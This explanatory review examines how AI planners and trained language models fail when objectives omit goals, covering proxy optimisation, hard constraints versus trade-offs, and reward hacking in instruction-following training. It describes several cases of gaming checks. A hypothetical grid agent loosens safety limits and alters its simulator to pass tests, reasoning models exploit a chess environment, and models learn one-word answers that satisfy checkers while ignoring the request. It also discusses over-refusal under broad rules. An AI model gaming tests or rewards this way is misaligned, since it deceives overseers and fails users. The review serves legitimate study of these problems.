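The worst case is when the gap between a plan's score and how well it meets the goal depends on how well it meets the goal. If the worst plans also have the most erratic scores, the highest scores will tend to belong to terrible plans. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an example where the expected value of the goal falls without limit as selection for high scores gets stronger, even though the gap averages zero for every kind of plan.

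An omitted goal usually breaks the independence assumption, because the gap is then whatever the omitted attributes contribute. Majka and El-Mhamdi later dropped that assumption. For the invented diner, the gap comes from travel time, which can't exceed the longest trip across the city. A planner that searched the whole country could find options with far larger errors.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommendation system whose users come to prefer whatever it has shown them. The test used to choose the system underestimated this effect. Among 100,000 candidate systems, the correlation between test score and real performance was 0.8. The best system had a real performance of 56,539, but the real performance of the one with the highest test score was only 986. The model of users is very simple, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't offer it as compelling evidence about real systems, but it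 shows how a planner that changes its users can produce the large errors that make a proxy dangerous.

### How much would a planner need to know?

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, calculate how much information a planner would need to make an incomplete list of goals safe. They study consequentialist objectives, which score outcomes and ignore how the agent brought them about. In their setting, an agent that knows its environment perfectly maximises an objective fixed in advance.

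Performance counts as catastrophic here when it falls below a threshold between two reference values. The upper value is the best an agent can do knowing nothing about either the environment or the person's wishes. A robot with an untrained controller, for example, will probably fall over. The lower value is what a fully competent agent achieves when it maximises a goal unrelated to the person's. This is much worse, because the agent has the skill to rearrange the world to suit that goal.

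The main theorem gives a minimum for the information that the objective must contain about the person's wishes if the agent is to stay above the threshold. It is the product of two factors:

- **Rarity** grows as good outcomes become rarer among all possible ones, because it takes more information to pick out a safe one.
- **Attainability** is 1 divided by the highest probability with which a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face.

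The second factor arises because whoever writes the objective doesn't know which outcomes will be possible. If each outcome has a one in a million chance of being possible, the objective has to identify about a million safe outcomes for the agent to be able to reach one.

The minimum size of the objective depends heavily on the numbers assumed. Suppose rewards run from −1 to 1, the safety threshold is 0.5 and an unrelated goal yields about 0.001. The rarity factor is then about 4 bits. With a one in a million chance of attaining any outcome, the objective needs at least 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is easily manageable. Marklund and colleagues reach a prohibitive total by supposing that one outcome could take terabytes to specify and that the agent would need millions or billions of them.

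The theorem also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is good gives no information about any other. Real preferences are related across outcomes. Someone who dislikes a fifty-minute journey to one restaurant will dislike it to most others, and the invented diner's whole utility formula has only three weights. A second theorem partly relaxes the assumption by sorting outcomes into groups, with equal rewards within each group and independent rewards between groups. The minimum can still be enormous if whole groups are hard to attain. Marklund and colleagues leave more realistic kinds of generalisation to future work.

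Another assumption is that what the person values is unrelated to which outcomes are possible. This is doubtful in places that people have built for themselves. The same researchers note in their later paper on defining catastrophe that people have shaped their surroundings to suit them and have evolved to want things the Earth provides, such as oxygen. They also call their earlier definition of catastrophe problematic because it relies on facts about what an agent with an unrelated goal would actually do, so they introduced the orthogonal value.

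Marklund and colleagues imagine a coding agent that runs software for an energy grid and earns rewards for reducing outages and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them. It then alters the simulator so that the software still passes, and the grid is at serious risk of a blackout. The utility company could forbid both tricks once it knew about them. They argue that no single failure is inevitable, but that there are too many possible failures to rule out beforehand.

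A third theorem, called Goldilocks' Law, is more encouraging. However little information the objective is allowed to contain, an agent can do better than one that knows nothing, given the right objective within that limit and the right level of optimisation. The theorem assumes that there are finitely many outcomes and policies (the agent's possible ways of behaving), and that some of the policies that look equally good in advance would turn out better than others. It doesn't say how to find the right objective or level of optimisation, which is a problem for general methods of limiting a planner.

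### When an omission does little harm

Most of these results describe what happens when optimisation is complete or the proxy is the worst of its kind. Ordinary mistakes are often much less serious. Marklund and colleagues say that most known examples of reward hacking are benign and that designers can typically correct them.

A weak optimiser may never reach the harmful range, but this protection lasts only while it stays weak. In the website example, the incomplete list was useful all the way to 5, 5, 5, 5, and a planner that stopped there would have done as well as one with the full list. With the heavy-tailed gap, keeping the best of 150 plans would have been fine.

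Spare resources also reduce the harm. Suppose the website starts at 1, 1, 1, 1, using only 4 of its 100 units. The planner can raise revenue and engagement to 7 each without lowering diversity or well-being, which takes true utility from 4 to 16. If it then optimises fully, diversity and well-being still fall to zero and true utility drops to 14.14, but the designers are much better off than when they started. A planner with a fixed target, such as revenue of at least 5, would have no reason to reduce the unmentioned attributes.

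Omitting a goal may also do no harm if progress on a stated goal comes with progress on the omitted one. The first theorem applies only if the planner can lower an unmentioned attribute and use the freed resources to raise a mentioned one. If a well-run kitchen produces both good food and clean plates, a diner who asks only for good food will probably get clean plates too, because neglecting the plates wouldn't improve the food.

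It can be hard to tell whether two goals rise together until someone optimises one of them. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that clicks and viewing time may once have seemed a reasonable guide to how recommendation systems should behave. The platforms then optimised these measures on an enormous scale, and critics have since blamed them for spreading misinformation, polarisation and anger.

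## When do hard constraints help, and when do they exclude what the person wants?

A constraint is the usual way to protect something that a goal leaves out. For example, a limit on travel time would have kept the invented diner away from P. But the diner's rating constraint ruled out R, the restaurant they would have liked most. Whether a constraint helps depends on whether the diner would really refuse every plan that violates it.

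### Why people write cutoffs

People usually state requirements as separate cutoffs, and a plan that fails any one of them is rejected. But when they judge a whole plan, they let its strengths make up for its weaknesses. Zhang and colleagues take both observations from older research on decision-making, including Hillel Einhorn's work on cutoffs and a 1976 book on trade-offs by Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa.

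A cutoff is easier to state than a trade-off because it concerns one attribute at a time, and a person can choose it before seeing any options. A trade-off requires a rate of exchange between two attributes, and few people know how many dollars a higher restaurant rating is worth to them. Cutoffs also save effort, because someone facing a thousand restaurants can discard most of them with one filter and then compare the rest carefully. This works less well when a planner does both the filtering and the comparing.

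Under the diner's formula, the highest price they would accept rises with the rating, so no single pair of cutoffs can match their preferences. Suppose they accept any restaurant worth at least 20 points, one point less than Q is worth. For a place five minutes away, they would pay up to $26 at a rating of 3.5, $32 at 3.8, $40 at 4.2 and $48 at 4.6. Cutoffs of "at least 3.5 and at most $48" admit a restaurant rated 3.5 that charges $48, which is worth only 9 points. Cutoffs of "at least 3.8 and at most $32" exclude both Q and R.

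A planner that minimises cost makes this worse, because it tends to choose plans that only just meet a cutoff. The diner's request gives no credit for a rating above 3.8, so if better restaurants cost more, the planner can save money by moving down towards 3.8. It stops there only because the constraint forbids going lower. Suppose the diner values each extra tenth of a rating point at $2. They would want a rating well above 3.8 if each tenth added $1 to the bill, and one below 3.8 if it added $3. The planner chooses 3.8 in both cases, although the diner meant it as the least they would put up with.

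### Writing a trade-off into the request

In the trade-off form that Zhang and colleagues use, the diner's rule could become "rated at least 3.8, or at least 3.3 if the price is under $20". R, rated 3.5 at $14, would then qualify, and the planner would pick it because it is the cheapest option that qualifies.

Lowering the cutoff to 3.3 would also have admitted R, but it would have let in a restaurant rated 3.4 that charges $35, which the diner would reject. The trade-off form admits a lower-rated restaurant only if its price is low enough to make up for the rating.

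Travel time is still missing from the request, so P stays in the search space. The table shows how each repair changes recall (the share of plans acceptable to the diner that the request allows) and precision (the share of plans allowed by the request that the diner would accept). Zhang and colleagues give a plan more weight the further its utility is from the threshold of acceptance, since people hardly care about borderline cases. With the threshold at 20, the weights are 17 for P, 1 for Q, 6 for R and 13 for S.

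| Request | Restaurants allowed | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated at least 3.8 | P, Q, S | 1/7 = 14% | 1/31 = 3% |
| With the trade-off | P, Q, R, S | 7/7 = 100% | 7/37 = 19% |
| With the trade-off and a 15-minute limit | Q, R, S | 7/7 = 100% | 7/20 = 35% |

Precision stays low in the last row because the request still allows S at $70. That does little harm here, since a planner looking for the lowest price will choose S only if nothing else has a table available.

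### The ReSHAPE experiments

Zhang and colleagues used a setup called ReSHAPE to measure how much a correct trade-off helps. An agent, a language model that can talk to the user, first revises the request. A separate planner then searches for a plan using only the revised specification. This separation lets the researchers tell whether a bad plan comes from the specification or the search.

The study used 88 travel tasks and 87 shopping tasks, built from two existing sets of planning problems. For each task, a program searched the available flights, hotels, restaurants or products for a worthwhile trade-off. It then created a simulated user who would accept that trade-off but whose request ruled it out. Each request had three conditions: a cutoff on the attribute the user would compromise on, a deal-breaker, and a budget. The agent was not told which condition was the deal-breaker.

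The simulated user has six preferences, weighted 1, 2 or 3 for low, medium or high importance. An option gains points for exceeding the user's expectations on an attribute and loses points for falling short. Overspending the budget by a tenth barely lowers the score, and overspending by half lowers it by 0.2 on a scale from −1 to 1. The user accepts a plan if it respects the deal-breaker and scores at most 0.05 below the best plan the original request allows.

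The agent has no access to these numbers. It can ask questions or show plans, and another language model puts the user's reactions into ordinary sentences. The researchers, however, could calculate exactly how many plans the user would accept. In the typical travel task, this was 0.06% of about 12 trillion possible plans.

In one task, two people want a three-day trip from Newark to Savannah for at most $1,400. They ask for lodging rated at least 3.0, which is their deal-breaker, and for restaurants that list no more than two cuisines on average. Only three of the 23 restaurants list so few, and the request allows 20 of 7.4 million possible plans. They would accept seven of those 20. But they care much more about the cost of meals than the number of cuisines. If the request also allows up to six cuisines where meals cost no more than $56, 2,680 plans qualify, and they would accept 81% of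 them.

The next table shows how often the planner delivered a plan the user would accept. The planner was one of two language models, Gemini 3.6 Flash or GPT-6 Luna.

| What the planner received | Travel, Gemini | Travel, GPT | Shopping, Gemini | Shopping, GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original request | 12% | 14% | 26% | 22% |
| No constraints | 8% | 11% | 9% | 11% |
| The original request with one correct trade-off | 55% | 47% | 38% | 57% |

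Removing every constraint gave the worst results throughout, although the planner still had to keep to fixed details such as the destination and dates. Even badly chosen constraints give a planner some information about what the person wants. In the Savannah task, the planner without constraints booked a room rated 1.0, which violated the deal-breaker.

The trade-off helped partly because it made plans easier to find. With Gemini as the planner, the original travel request led to a plan in 66% of tasks, compared with 94% after the trade-off was added. Among the tasks where Gemini produced a plan, the share with a plan the user would accept also rose, from about 18% to 59%.

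These results are for tasks where a trade-off was worth finding. The program kept a task only if some excluded plan beat the best allowed one by at least 0.05 and the trade-off worked better than simple repairs such as raising the budget. When a travel task failed these checks, the researchers adjusted it, for instance by changing the stated budget or the prices in one category. The jump from 12% to 55% is therefore an estimate of what a planner loses by missing a worthwhile trade-off. Such trade-offs may be much less common in ordinary requests, and these results don't measure how often they occur there.

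### Asking questions and showing plans

The researchers, who knew what the user wanted, set the correct trade-off in these tests. The agents had to discover it by asking questions and showing plans, with a combined total of at most ten. Zhang and colleagues tested 14 combinations of language model and agent software on the travel tasks and eight on the shopping tasks.

The agents mostly stayed too close to the original request. In travel, the best agent allowed 32% of what the user would accept, by weight, compared with 54% for the correct trade-off. In shopping, none allowed more than 13%, compared with 53%. The agents spent three quarters of their actions asking questions and checking plans on their own, and only a tenth showing the user a plan. In travel, agents that showed more plans outside the current request also recovered more of the acceptable ones (rank correlation 0.90).

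Stronger models might both show more plans and revise requests better, so the researchers also held the model fixed and allowed it only one type of interaction at a time. They tested Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent, with Gemini doing the planning in both cases. Recall and precision in the table are for the Gemini agent.

| How the agent revised the travel request | Recall | Precision | Accepted plans, Gemini agent | Accepted plans, Claude agent |
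|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking about preferences | 9.6% | 14.7% | 22% | 14% |
| Checking plans without consulting the user | 22.9% | 6.9% | 19% | 19% |
| Showing one excluded plan at a time | 43.6% | 14.2% | 35% | 39% |
| Showing pairs of plans to test a possible trade-off | 28.6% | 14.6% | 26% | 32% |

Both agents did better when they showed plans than when they asked questions. In the Savannah task, the agent that could only ask used all ten questions and learned that the user preferred fewer cuisines and had no strong view on transport costs, but it left the request unchanged. The agent that showed plans found that the user would reluctantly accept one with three cuisines on average, so it raised the limit to three and kept going. It ended with a limit of four cuisines and a budget of $1,538, and the planner found a trip for $1,514 that the user accepted.

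The comparison is less fair than it looks, though, because the rules let an agent ask only which direction the user preferred on one attribute, or how important that attribute was. It could not ask about tradeoffs, as a sensible travel agent would, with questions like "Would you accept more cuisines if meals were much cheaper?" Real people's answers to such questions might still be unreliable, given the evidence that people weigh attributes differently when they name a figure than when they choose between options. The experiment supports showing plans over asking about single attributes, but it didn't test whether questions about tradeoffs would do better.

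Showing excluded plans also gave no clear advantage over letting agents mix methods freely. With Gemini 3.6 Flash, the agents that could mix methods reached 31% to 36% acceptance, about the same as the agent that only showed excluded plans. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, they reached 43% to 47%, compared with 39% for the agent that only showed excluded plans. The agents that could mix methods made narrower but more precise revisions.

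### Why a planner needs more plans first and better ones later

A planner delivers only one plan, so it needs only enough acceptable plans to have a fair chance of finding one. In 14 steps, the planner found none of the 20 plans that the original Savannah request allowed, although seven of them were acceptable. When allowed plans are this hard to find, allowing more helps even if many of them are bad.

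Once the search space holds thousands of acceptable plans, doubling their number does little to improve the planner's chance of success. Because the planner can't observe the person's true utility, that chance then depends mostly on the share of allowed plans that are acceptable. In the experiments, acceptance stopped rising after about four units of feedback, while recall kept rising. The agent that showed one excluded plan at a time ended with nearly the same recall as the correct trade-off but only half the precision, and the user accepted its plans 20 percentage points less often.

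That agent was imprecise because after each acceptance it usually loosened a cutoff for all plans, even though the user may have accepted the plan only because something else about it was good. The difficult part is guessing which attribute made up for which, and the agent wrote a meaningful trade-off in only 9% of tasks. The agent that tested pairs of plans did so in 28 of the 88 tasks, and in those its revisions were nearly as good as the correct trade-off. In the other 60, it did worse than the agent that simply showed excluded plans.

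Zhang and colleagues suggest using early feedback to identify options the request wrongly excludes, and later feedback to filter out options the user would reject. This order makes sense for requests that start out far too narrow, as theirs did by design. But the request from the diner who forgot travel time is also too broad, because it doesn't limit travel time, so the planner should be more selective about that from the start.

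### How closely does the simulated user resemble a person?

To check the simulated user, Zhang and colleagues gave each of 20 students six travel scenarios. A scenario described a traveller's priorities and offered two plans, one that met the original request and one that didn't. The second plan was better in some other way, which the traveller cared about in some scenarios and thought unimportant in others.

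Participants chose the plan outside the request in 42 of 60 cases when the compensation mattered to the traveller, and in 11 of 60 when it didn't. Their choices matched the simulated user's 76% of the time, which was the highest rate any fixed set of answers could have reached, because participants disagreed with one another.

This is good evidence that the planted trade-offs are reasonable, but the participants were choosing for someone else whose priorities they had been given, so they didn't have to work out what they wanted themselves. The check therefore doesn't show that real travellers write requests like these, and some are odd. Few people are likely to insist on restaurants that list at most two cuisines.

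The simulated user also has fixed preferences and judges every plan exactly. If people partly construct their preferences while looking at options, showing them plans may change which ones they would accept, so recall and precision would not have a stable meaning. Each task also contains only one planted trade-off, between two attributes of the same category. A real traveller might accept a worse hotel to afford a better flight and an earlier flight to get a better hotel. Ten units of feedback would be less likely to uncover all of a user's trade-offs if there were several.

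### Constraints that should stay hard

Some constraints should not give way however attractive the rest of the plan is. Zhou, Chen and He (2026), in *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization*, propose a decision rule with two steps:

1. Discard every action that violates a constraint that applies in the situation.
2. From the remaining actions, choose the one that best satisfies the person's preferences.

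A rule like this is lexicographic. It works like alphabetical order, where the second letters of two words matter only if the first letters are the same. Zhou and colleagues want this kind of rule for privacy, legality, honesty, consent, severe safety risks and the protection of third parties. A helpful answer that exposes someone's private data should rank below a less helpful one that doesn't, however large the difference in helpfulness.

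A single score can imitate such a rule if the penalty for a violation is large enough. The diner's formula never exceeds 50, because ratings stop at 5, so subtracting 1,000 points for peanuts would rule out every dish that contains them. But a planner works with estimates, and if it can greatly overestimate a plan's benefits, a long enough search may find a plan whose apparent benefits outweigh the penalty. A filter prevents this because a plan must pass it before any benefits count. However, a planner can still find a plan that the filter passes by mistake, and a model trained on the filter's decisions can learn to produce such plans.

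Zhou and colleagues also give a short proof that a weighted score can fail whatever its weights. Suppose an assistant scores possible actions for helpfulness and other qualities, and two requests to summarise a document produce identical scores. The first document is the user's own, while the second contains someone else's private data. The assistant should summarise the first document but not the second, yet a formula that uses only the scores must rank the actions the same way in both cases. Zhou and colleagues accept that the remedy is to include whatever fact distinguishes the cases. The proof is therefore mainly a reason to find out which constraints apply, and it doesn't show that a well-informed score would fail.

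Absolute priority also causes trouble when a violation is possible but not certain. Nearly every restaurant kitchen carries some risk of peanut traces. If avoiding peanuts always comes first, the planner must prefer a restaurant with a risk of one in a million to one with a risk of one in 900,000, even if the safer one has terrible food and is an hour away. It must also prefer staying at home to either restaurant. Zhou and colleagues allow for this by setting thresholds on risk. A planner that minimises cost may then choose a restaurant just inside the threshold, as it does with ratings, so the threshold has to be a level of risk the diner would be content with.

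The diner can waive their own rules but not other people's. Suppose the planner could get a table at restaurant Q by cancelling a stranger's booking. Showing the diner this plan would reveal whether the diner objects, but the stranger would have no say. Showing people plans outside their request therefore works well for testing their own preferences but poorly for testing constraints that protect someone else. Those constraints have to come from the law, the planner's designers or the people affected.

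Microsoft AI's draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, released for public consultation in September 2026, sets a similar order of priority for Microsoft's own models. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, describes a 37-page document for guiding model development in 2027 and beyond. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the draft ranks human control above finishing a task and requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Under that rule, the reasoning models that exploited flaws in a chess environment to register a win would have had to lose. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, so there is no evidence about how well models would follow it.

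Admitting failure also has a practical advantage, because a diner who hears that no table fits the request can change it. If the planner instead works around a constraint to get a table, the diner doesn't learn that anything was wrong. The rule still lets a planner question a constraint. Booking R without telling the diner would be working around the 3.8 cutoff, but the planner can show them R and ask whether they would make an exception.

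Hard rules cause problems when they are too broad. Zhou and colleagues warn that systems may refuse harmless requests, and propose measuring how often a system refuses or holds back help in low-risk situations. They also point out that a system that misjudges the situation will apply the wrong constraints, making it too cautious in some cases and not cautious enough in others. Their paper contains no experiments, so it doesn't show how often either mistake would happen.

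### When constraints conflict

Sometimes no plan meets every constraint. Suppose the diner asks for a restaurant rated at least 4.5, for at most $40, within 15 minutes. S is too expensive, Q and R are rated too low, and P is both rated too low and too far away. Dropping either the rating limit or the price limit would make a plan possible, but dropping only the travel limit would not.

Zhang and colleagues describe a family of methods for finding small or low-priority changes that make a request achievable again. Here, counting the dropped constraints produces a tie. A priority order would break the tie, but not necessarily well. If the diner has ranked rating above price, the planner gives up the price limit and chooses S for $70, which is worth 7 points. If it had lowered the rating limit to 4.2 instead, it would have chosen Q, which is worth 21 points. The ranking determines which constraint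 the planner gives up first, but not how much of one is worth giving up for the other.

A more useful reply would offer the diner both S, which meets the rating requirement but costs $30 too much, and Q, which meets the price limit but falls 0.3 points short on rating. The diner could then choose between two real restaurants without having to put a price on a tenth of a point.

Zhou and colleagues let a system choose to ask for clarification, refuse, request confirmation or refer the matter to a human when nothing satisfies all its constraints. They don't say exactly when to choose each action, but the source of the conflict is a reasonable guide. The diner can settle a conflict between rating and price. If every available restaurant cooks with peanuts, the planner should report that it found nothing suitable. If the only solution affects the stranger's booking, the diner's approval isn't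 enough.

Methods that repair conflicts start only when no plan is possible, so they can also miss a constraint that excludes what the person wants but leaves other plans. The diner's original request allowed three restaurants, so these methods would never have flagged the 3.8 cutoff. They would not have started on any ReSHAPE task either, since each original request allowed at least one plan.

### Constraints revealed during planning

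Planners also face constraints they learn about only after proposing something. *AdaPlanBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 307 household tasks, such as getting wrinkles out of a suit. Each task had hidden world constraints, which concern what is available ("there is no iron at home"), and hidden user constraints, which concern what the person wants, such as avoiding tools that generate high heat. At the main difficulty level, a task had about 20 world constraints and 22 user constraints.

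A language model proposed a plan, and other models checked it against the hidden list. A simulated user then told the planner which constraints it had violated, and the planner tried again. The exchange ended when a plan violated no constraints, the planner ran out of turns, or two turns in a row revealed no new constraint. To count as a success, the final plan also had to score at least 4 out of 5 on each of four criteria: whether the tools were available, whether they could physically work as described, whether the plan would accomplish the task, and whether it was safe.

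| Model | Final plan met every constraint | Final plan was also good enough |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90% | 68% |
| GPT-5-Mini | 85% | 62% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 90% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 77% | 36% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 91% | 35% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 84% | 29% |
| Qwen3-32B | 80% | 18% |

These models are well behind the best ones of late 2026, so their scores are a poor guide to what current planners can do. The gap between the two columns is more interesting. Gemini-3.1-Pro met every constraint more often than any other model, but a plan that did so could still fail, and only about a third of its tasks ended in a good plan.

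The researchers tried two remedies. Reminding the models of every constraint revealed so far typically raised the rate at which they met constraints by 5 to 15 percentage points, but it improved final success by less than 3 points for three of the four models tested. Forgetting was therefore only a small part of the problem. Telling the models what was wrong with a poor plan raised success by about 10 points, but the share of plans that met every constraint fell by about 20 points for two commercial models and 40 points for two open ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models concentrated on the latest complaint and neglected earlier ones.

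Across the ten models tested, those that ran into more new constraints per turn also tended to succeed more often, with a correlation of about 0.9. Liu and colleagues think these models may have been better at coming up with different plans after a rejection. If so, early rejections can be a sign of useful exploration, although a comparison of ten models can't rule out that the better models ran into more constraints and succeeded more often without one causing the other.

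User constraints made the tasks harder than world constraints did. A missing iron rules out one tool, but a dislike of high heat may rule out an iron, a steamer and a hairdryer. The researchers added to the difficulty by having language models propose plans, turning the tools in those plans into constraints, and then repeating the process with the constraints added so far. The constraints therefore tend to block the solutions a language model would think of first, and few households would have so many obstacles at once.

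AdaPlanBench starts with too wide a search space and narrows it with every objection, whereas ReSHAPE starts with one that is too narrow. AdaPlanBench never lets the user make an exception. Someone who says "I am concerned about using tools that generate high heat" might well allow thirty seconds of steam if a suit has to be ready in ten minutes, but the test counts that plan as a failure. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that real preferences are often softer and vaguer than their format allows. A planner could do well on this test by obeying a growing list of rules and still miss the plan the person would have chosen.

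## What does a model learn when it is rewarded for satisfying listed constraints?

Developers also use lists of constraints to train language models. Most of these constraints concern the form of an answer, such as its length or a keyword it must contain, because a short program can check them cheaply. Training usually goes like this:

1. The developers take an ordinary request and add one or more constraints.
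2. The model writes several answers to the same prompt.
3. A program checks each answer against each constraint, and the results determine the reward.
4. The training algorithm makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely in future, and the others less likely.

Suppose the prompt is "Suggest a restaurant for tonight. Use at most 60 words and include the word 'parking'." The one-word answer "Parking" earns the same reward as a good suggestion, because it meets both constraints and the program that assigns the reward never compares the answer with the request.

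A tie alone wouldn't push the model towards the useless answer, but longer answers usually have more chances to break a rule. If each sentence has a 5% chance of breaking one, a ten-sentence answer passes about 60% of the time and a one-sentence answer passes 95% of the time. Content adds no reward, so the model gets more reward on average by dropping it, much as the theorem on unmentioned attributes predicts.

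Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, use Bayes' rule to identify what the reward leaves out. For a request x, constraints c and an answer y,

log p(y | x, c) = log p(c | x, y) + log p(y | x) − log p(c | x)

The first term on the right measures whether the answer meets the constraints. The second measures how likely the answer is given the request alone, and the third is the same for every answer. The constraint reward is a proxy for only the first term. "Parking" scores perfectly on the first term and very badly on the second.

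### IFEval, IFBench and IFTrain

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu et al., 2023) introduced IFEval, a test with 541 prompts and 25 types of checkable constraint. Even simple checks give wrong results in some cases. For example, a program looking for the closing line "P.S. I do like the cake" would fail an answer that puts the sentence in bold. IFEval therefore also has a loose score, which passes an answer if any of eight slightly cleaned-up versions passes. But the loose score can also pass an answer that breaks a word limit.

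By 2025, even some very small models scored above 80% on IFEval, which tests 25 types of constraint. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, suspected that models had learned only those types. They built a new test, IFBench, with 58 other types, and leading models of the time, such as Claude 4 Sonnet, scored below 50%. They also released IFTrain, a set of 29 further types for training, each with its own checking program.

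Training on such constraints raised both scores considerably, but the answers got worse in other ways. GPT-4.1 rated answers from the model before training higher on how well they addressed the request with the constraint removed. One maths problem asked how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise profit, and its constraints required at least 972 words, several highlighted passages and certain keywords. The trained model repeated the keywords in bold over and over and never mentioned flowers or profit.

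As a remedy, Pyatkin and colleagues also used a reward model that scores an answer's overall quality. An answer that had earned any reward for satisfying constraints gained 1 point if its quality score was above 7, which was roughly the average, and otherwise lost half a point. The table shows the results for an 8-billion-parameter model, including its score on AlpacaEval 2, a general test of answer quality.

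| Training | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before constraint training | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Constraint reward only | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Constraint reward and quality signal | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

With the quality signal, the model regained most of what it had lost on AlpacaEval 2, but its gain on IFBench shrank from 19 points to less than 5. Part of the original gain may have depended on the model neglecting the request.

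### The LIFT experiment

Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026), in *LIFT*, trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on IFTrain with a reward of 1 for meeting every constraint in a prompt and 1/256 otherwise. The reward reached its maximum by step 180. By then, the median length of answers to held-out prompts had fallen from 114 words to 28.5, and by step 390 it was 18.

One task was to write a chapter of an alternate history of the Xinhai Revolution of 1911–1912 without repeating any word more than four times. The model answered only "China" and received full marks.

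Goldstein and colleagues built an alternative, LIFT-Train, which includes the content of the task in the reward. Each prompt asks for a document on a topic, usually gives an outline to follow, and sets conditions for particular sections. In a document on the Ice Hockey World Championships, for example, the history section must cover the first official tournament, use the word "tournament" at least three times and be in German. Programs check the keywords and the language, and a language model judges the content. Following the outline counts for 10% of the reward and all the other conditions for 90%.

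They say that an answer that met every formatting condition but had no meaningful content would score close to zero. Their description of the scoring doesn't support this, because the 90% also covers keywords, languages, capital letters and emoji. The tasks draw similar numbers of program-checked and judged conditions, so such an answer could probably still get around half the reward. But it couldn't get the maximum, so the model could always earn more by writing about the topic.

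The next table gives percentage scores at step 180. LIFT-Bench is the test version of LIFT-Train. AdvancedIF and ComplexBench are tests that neither training set was built to match.

| Test | Before training | After IFTrain | After LIFT-Train |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 71.2 | 76.4 | 72.3 |
| IFBench | 27.0 | 43.0 | 27.8 |
| LIFT-Bench | 42.3 | 45.1 | 82.2 |
| AdvancedIF | 39.2 | 37.4 | 40.1 |
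| ComplexBench | 32.4 | 31.6 | 32.7 |

Each training set mainly improved scores on the tests that resemble it. The 40-point gain on LIFT-Bench is weak evidence of better writing, because the benchmark and the reward use the same scoring function. LIFT-Train barely improved IFBench scores, so it avoided the collapse without teaching the skill that IFTrain teaches.

IFTrain lowered the two outside test scores by 1.8 and 0.8 points, and LIFT-Train raised them by 0.9 and 0.3. These changes are small and could be due to chance, since the comparison gives no margins of error. Still, the IFTrain model's scores fell surprisingly little given that its typical answer had shrunk by three quarters, perhaps because the shrinking occurred mainly on prompts like those in IFTrain.

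An overall score can also hide losses. Yoon and colleagues tested a different model, Tülu 3 8B, before and after training on similar constraints, and split ComplexBench into four parts. After training, the model's score for the usefulness and accuracy of its answers fell from 58.9 to 50.0, while its score for format rose from 51.4 to 55.4.

### How good is the comparison?

LIFT-Train differs from IFTrain in its prompts as well as its reward. A prompt that asks for a document with several sections encourages a long answer, which might explain why answers stayed between 389 and 533.5 words. To check this, Goldstein and colleagues also trained on "flat" prompts only, and the answers still didn't shrink. Flat prompts have no outline and apply every condition to the whole answer, as IFEval does.

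This control rules out the outline as an explanation, but the topics still differ. The flat prompts ask for documents about subjects from a list of Wikipedia articles, whereas IFTrain adds its constraints to a mixture of requests that includes maths problems. IFTrain also has some constraints that directly penalise long responses, such as a ban on using any word twice, and the standard LIFT-Train pool has no constraints of this kind.

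A run on the larger Qwen3-32B provides a little more evidence. One of its training mixtures added constraints from IFTrain to the LIFT-Train pool and scored about the same overall as the other mixtures. But Goldstein and colleagues report the direct comparison with IFTrain only for the 7-billion-parameter model. A cleaner test would keep IFTrain's prompts and constraints and change only the reward.

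### Missing task, uniform constraints or literal checker?

Yoon and colleagues trained models on the same 95,373 prompts with and without a correction called CALIF, which makes the reward depend on the request as well as the constraints. Before training, the original model answers each prompt twice, once with the constraints and once without. CALIF then measures how likely each answer is as a reply to the request alone, which gives a lower and an upper limit. During training, an answer that meets at least one constraint earns a small bonus if its own likelihood falls between the limits, and nothing at all if it falls above the upper limit.

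The upper limit matters because likelihood is itself a proxy. The table shows the results for Qwen3-1.7B under different rewards. Another language model rated answer quality from 1 to 10.

| Reward | IFBench score | Answer quality | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.2 | 3.98 | 485 |
| Constraints only | 41.4 | 2.16 | 152 |
| Constraints plus likelihood, without limits | 36.8 | 1.91 | 1,677 |
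| Constraints plus CALIF | 28.8 | 4.01 | 550 |

When the reward simply rose with likelihood, the model wrote long, repetitive text, because repetition is easy to predict, and quality was lower than with no correction. With both limits, quality stayed where it was before training and the IFBench score still rose. Across five model settings, constraint training alone lowered average quality from 4.51 to 2.96, while CALIF left it at 4.59. However, CALIF kept only about 43% of the improvement in meeting constraints.

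These results strongly suggest that leaving the task out of the reward is the main cause of the drop in quality, since only the reward changed while the prompts and constraints stayed the same. The quality signal that Pyatkin and colleagues added also supports this explanation. So does Yoon and colleagues' finding that quality dropped most on constraints about individual words, which were the hardest for the original models. A model can meet an easy constraint and still answer the question, so it gains little by dropping the answer.

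Another possible explanation is that the constraints are too uniform, because nearly all of them concern wording and layout. Pyatkin and colleagues found that training on more types of constraint helped models follow types they had not seen, but a model can follow every constraint without addressing the request. "China" would still earn full marks if IFTrain had a thousand types of constraint, as long as none of them required a chapter of history. None of these experiments varied the range of constraints while measuring whether answers addressed the request, so uniformity may still make them less likely to do so.

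The checker may also be too literal. *IFDECORATOR* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a prompt that asks for a blog title in double angle brackets, "like <<title>>". A model can copy "<<title>>" exactly, and a program that looks only for the brackets will pass it. A more sensible checker would catch this, but if the constraint were to repeat no word more than four times, it would still have to pass the answer "China", which meets that constraint.

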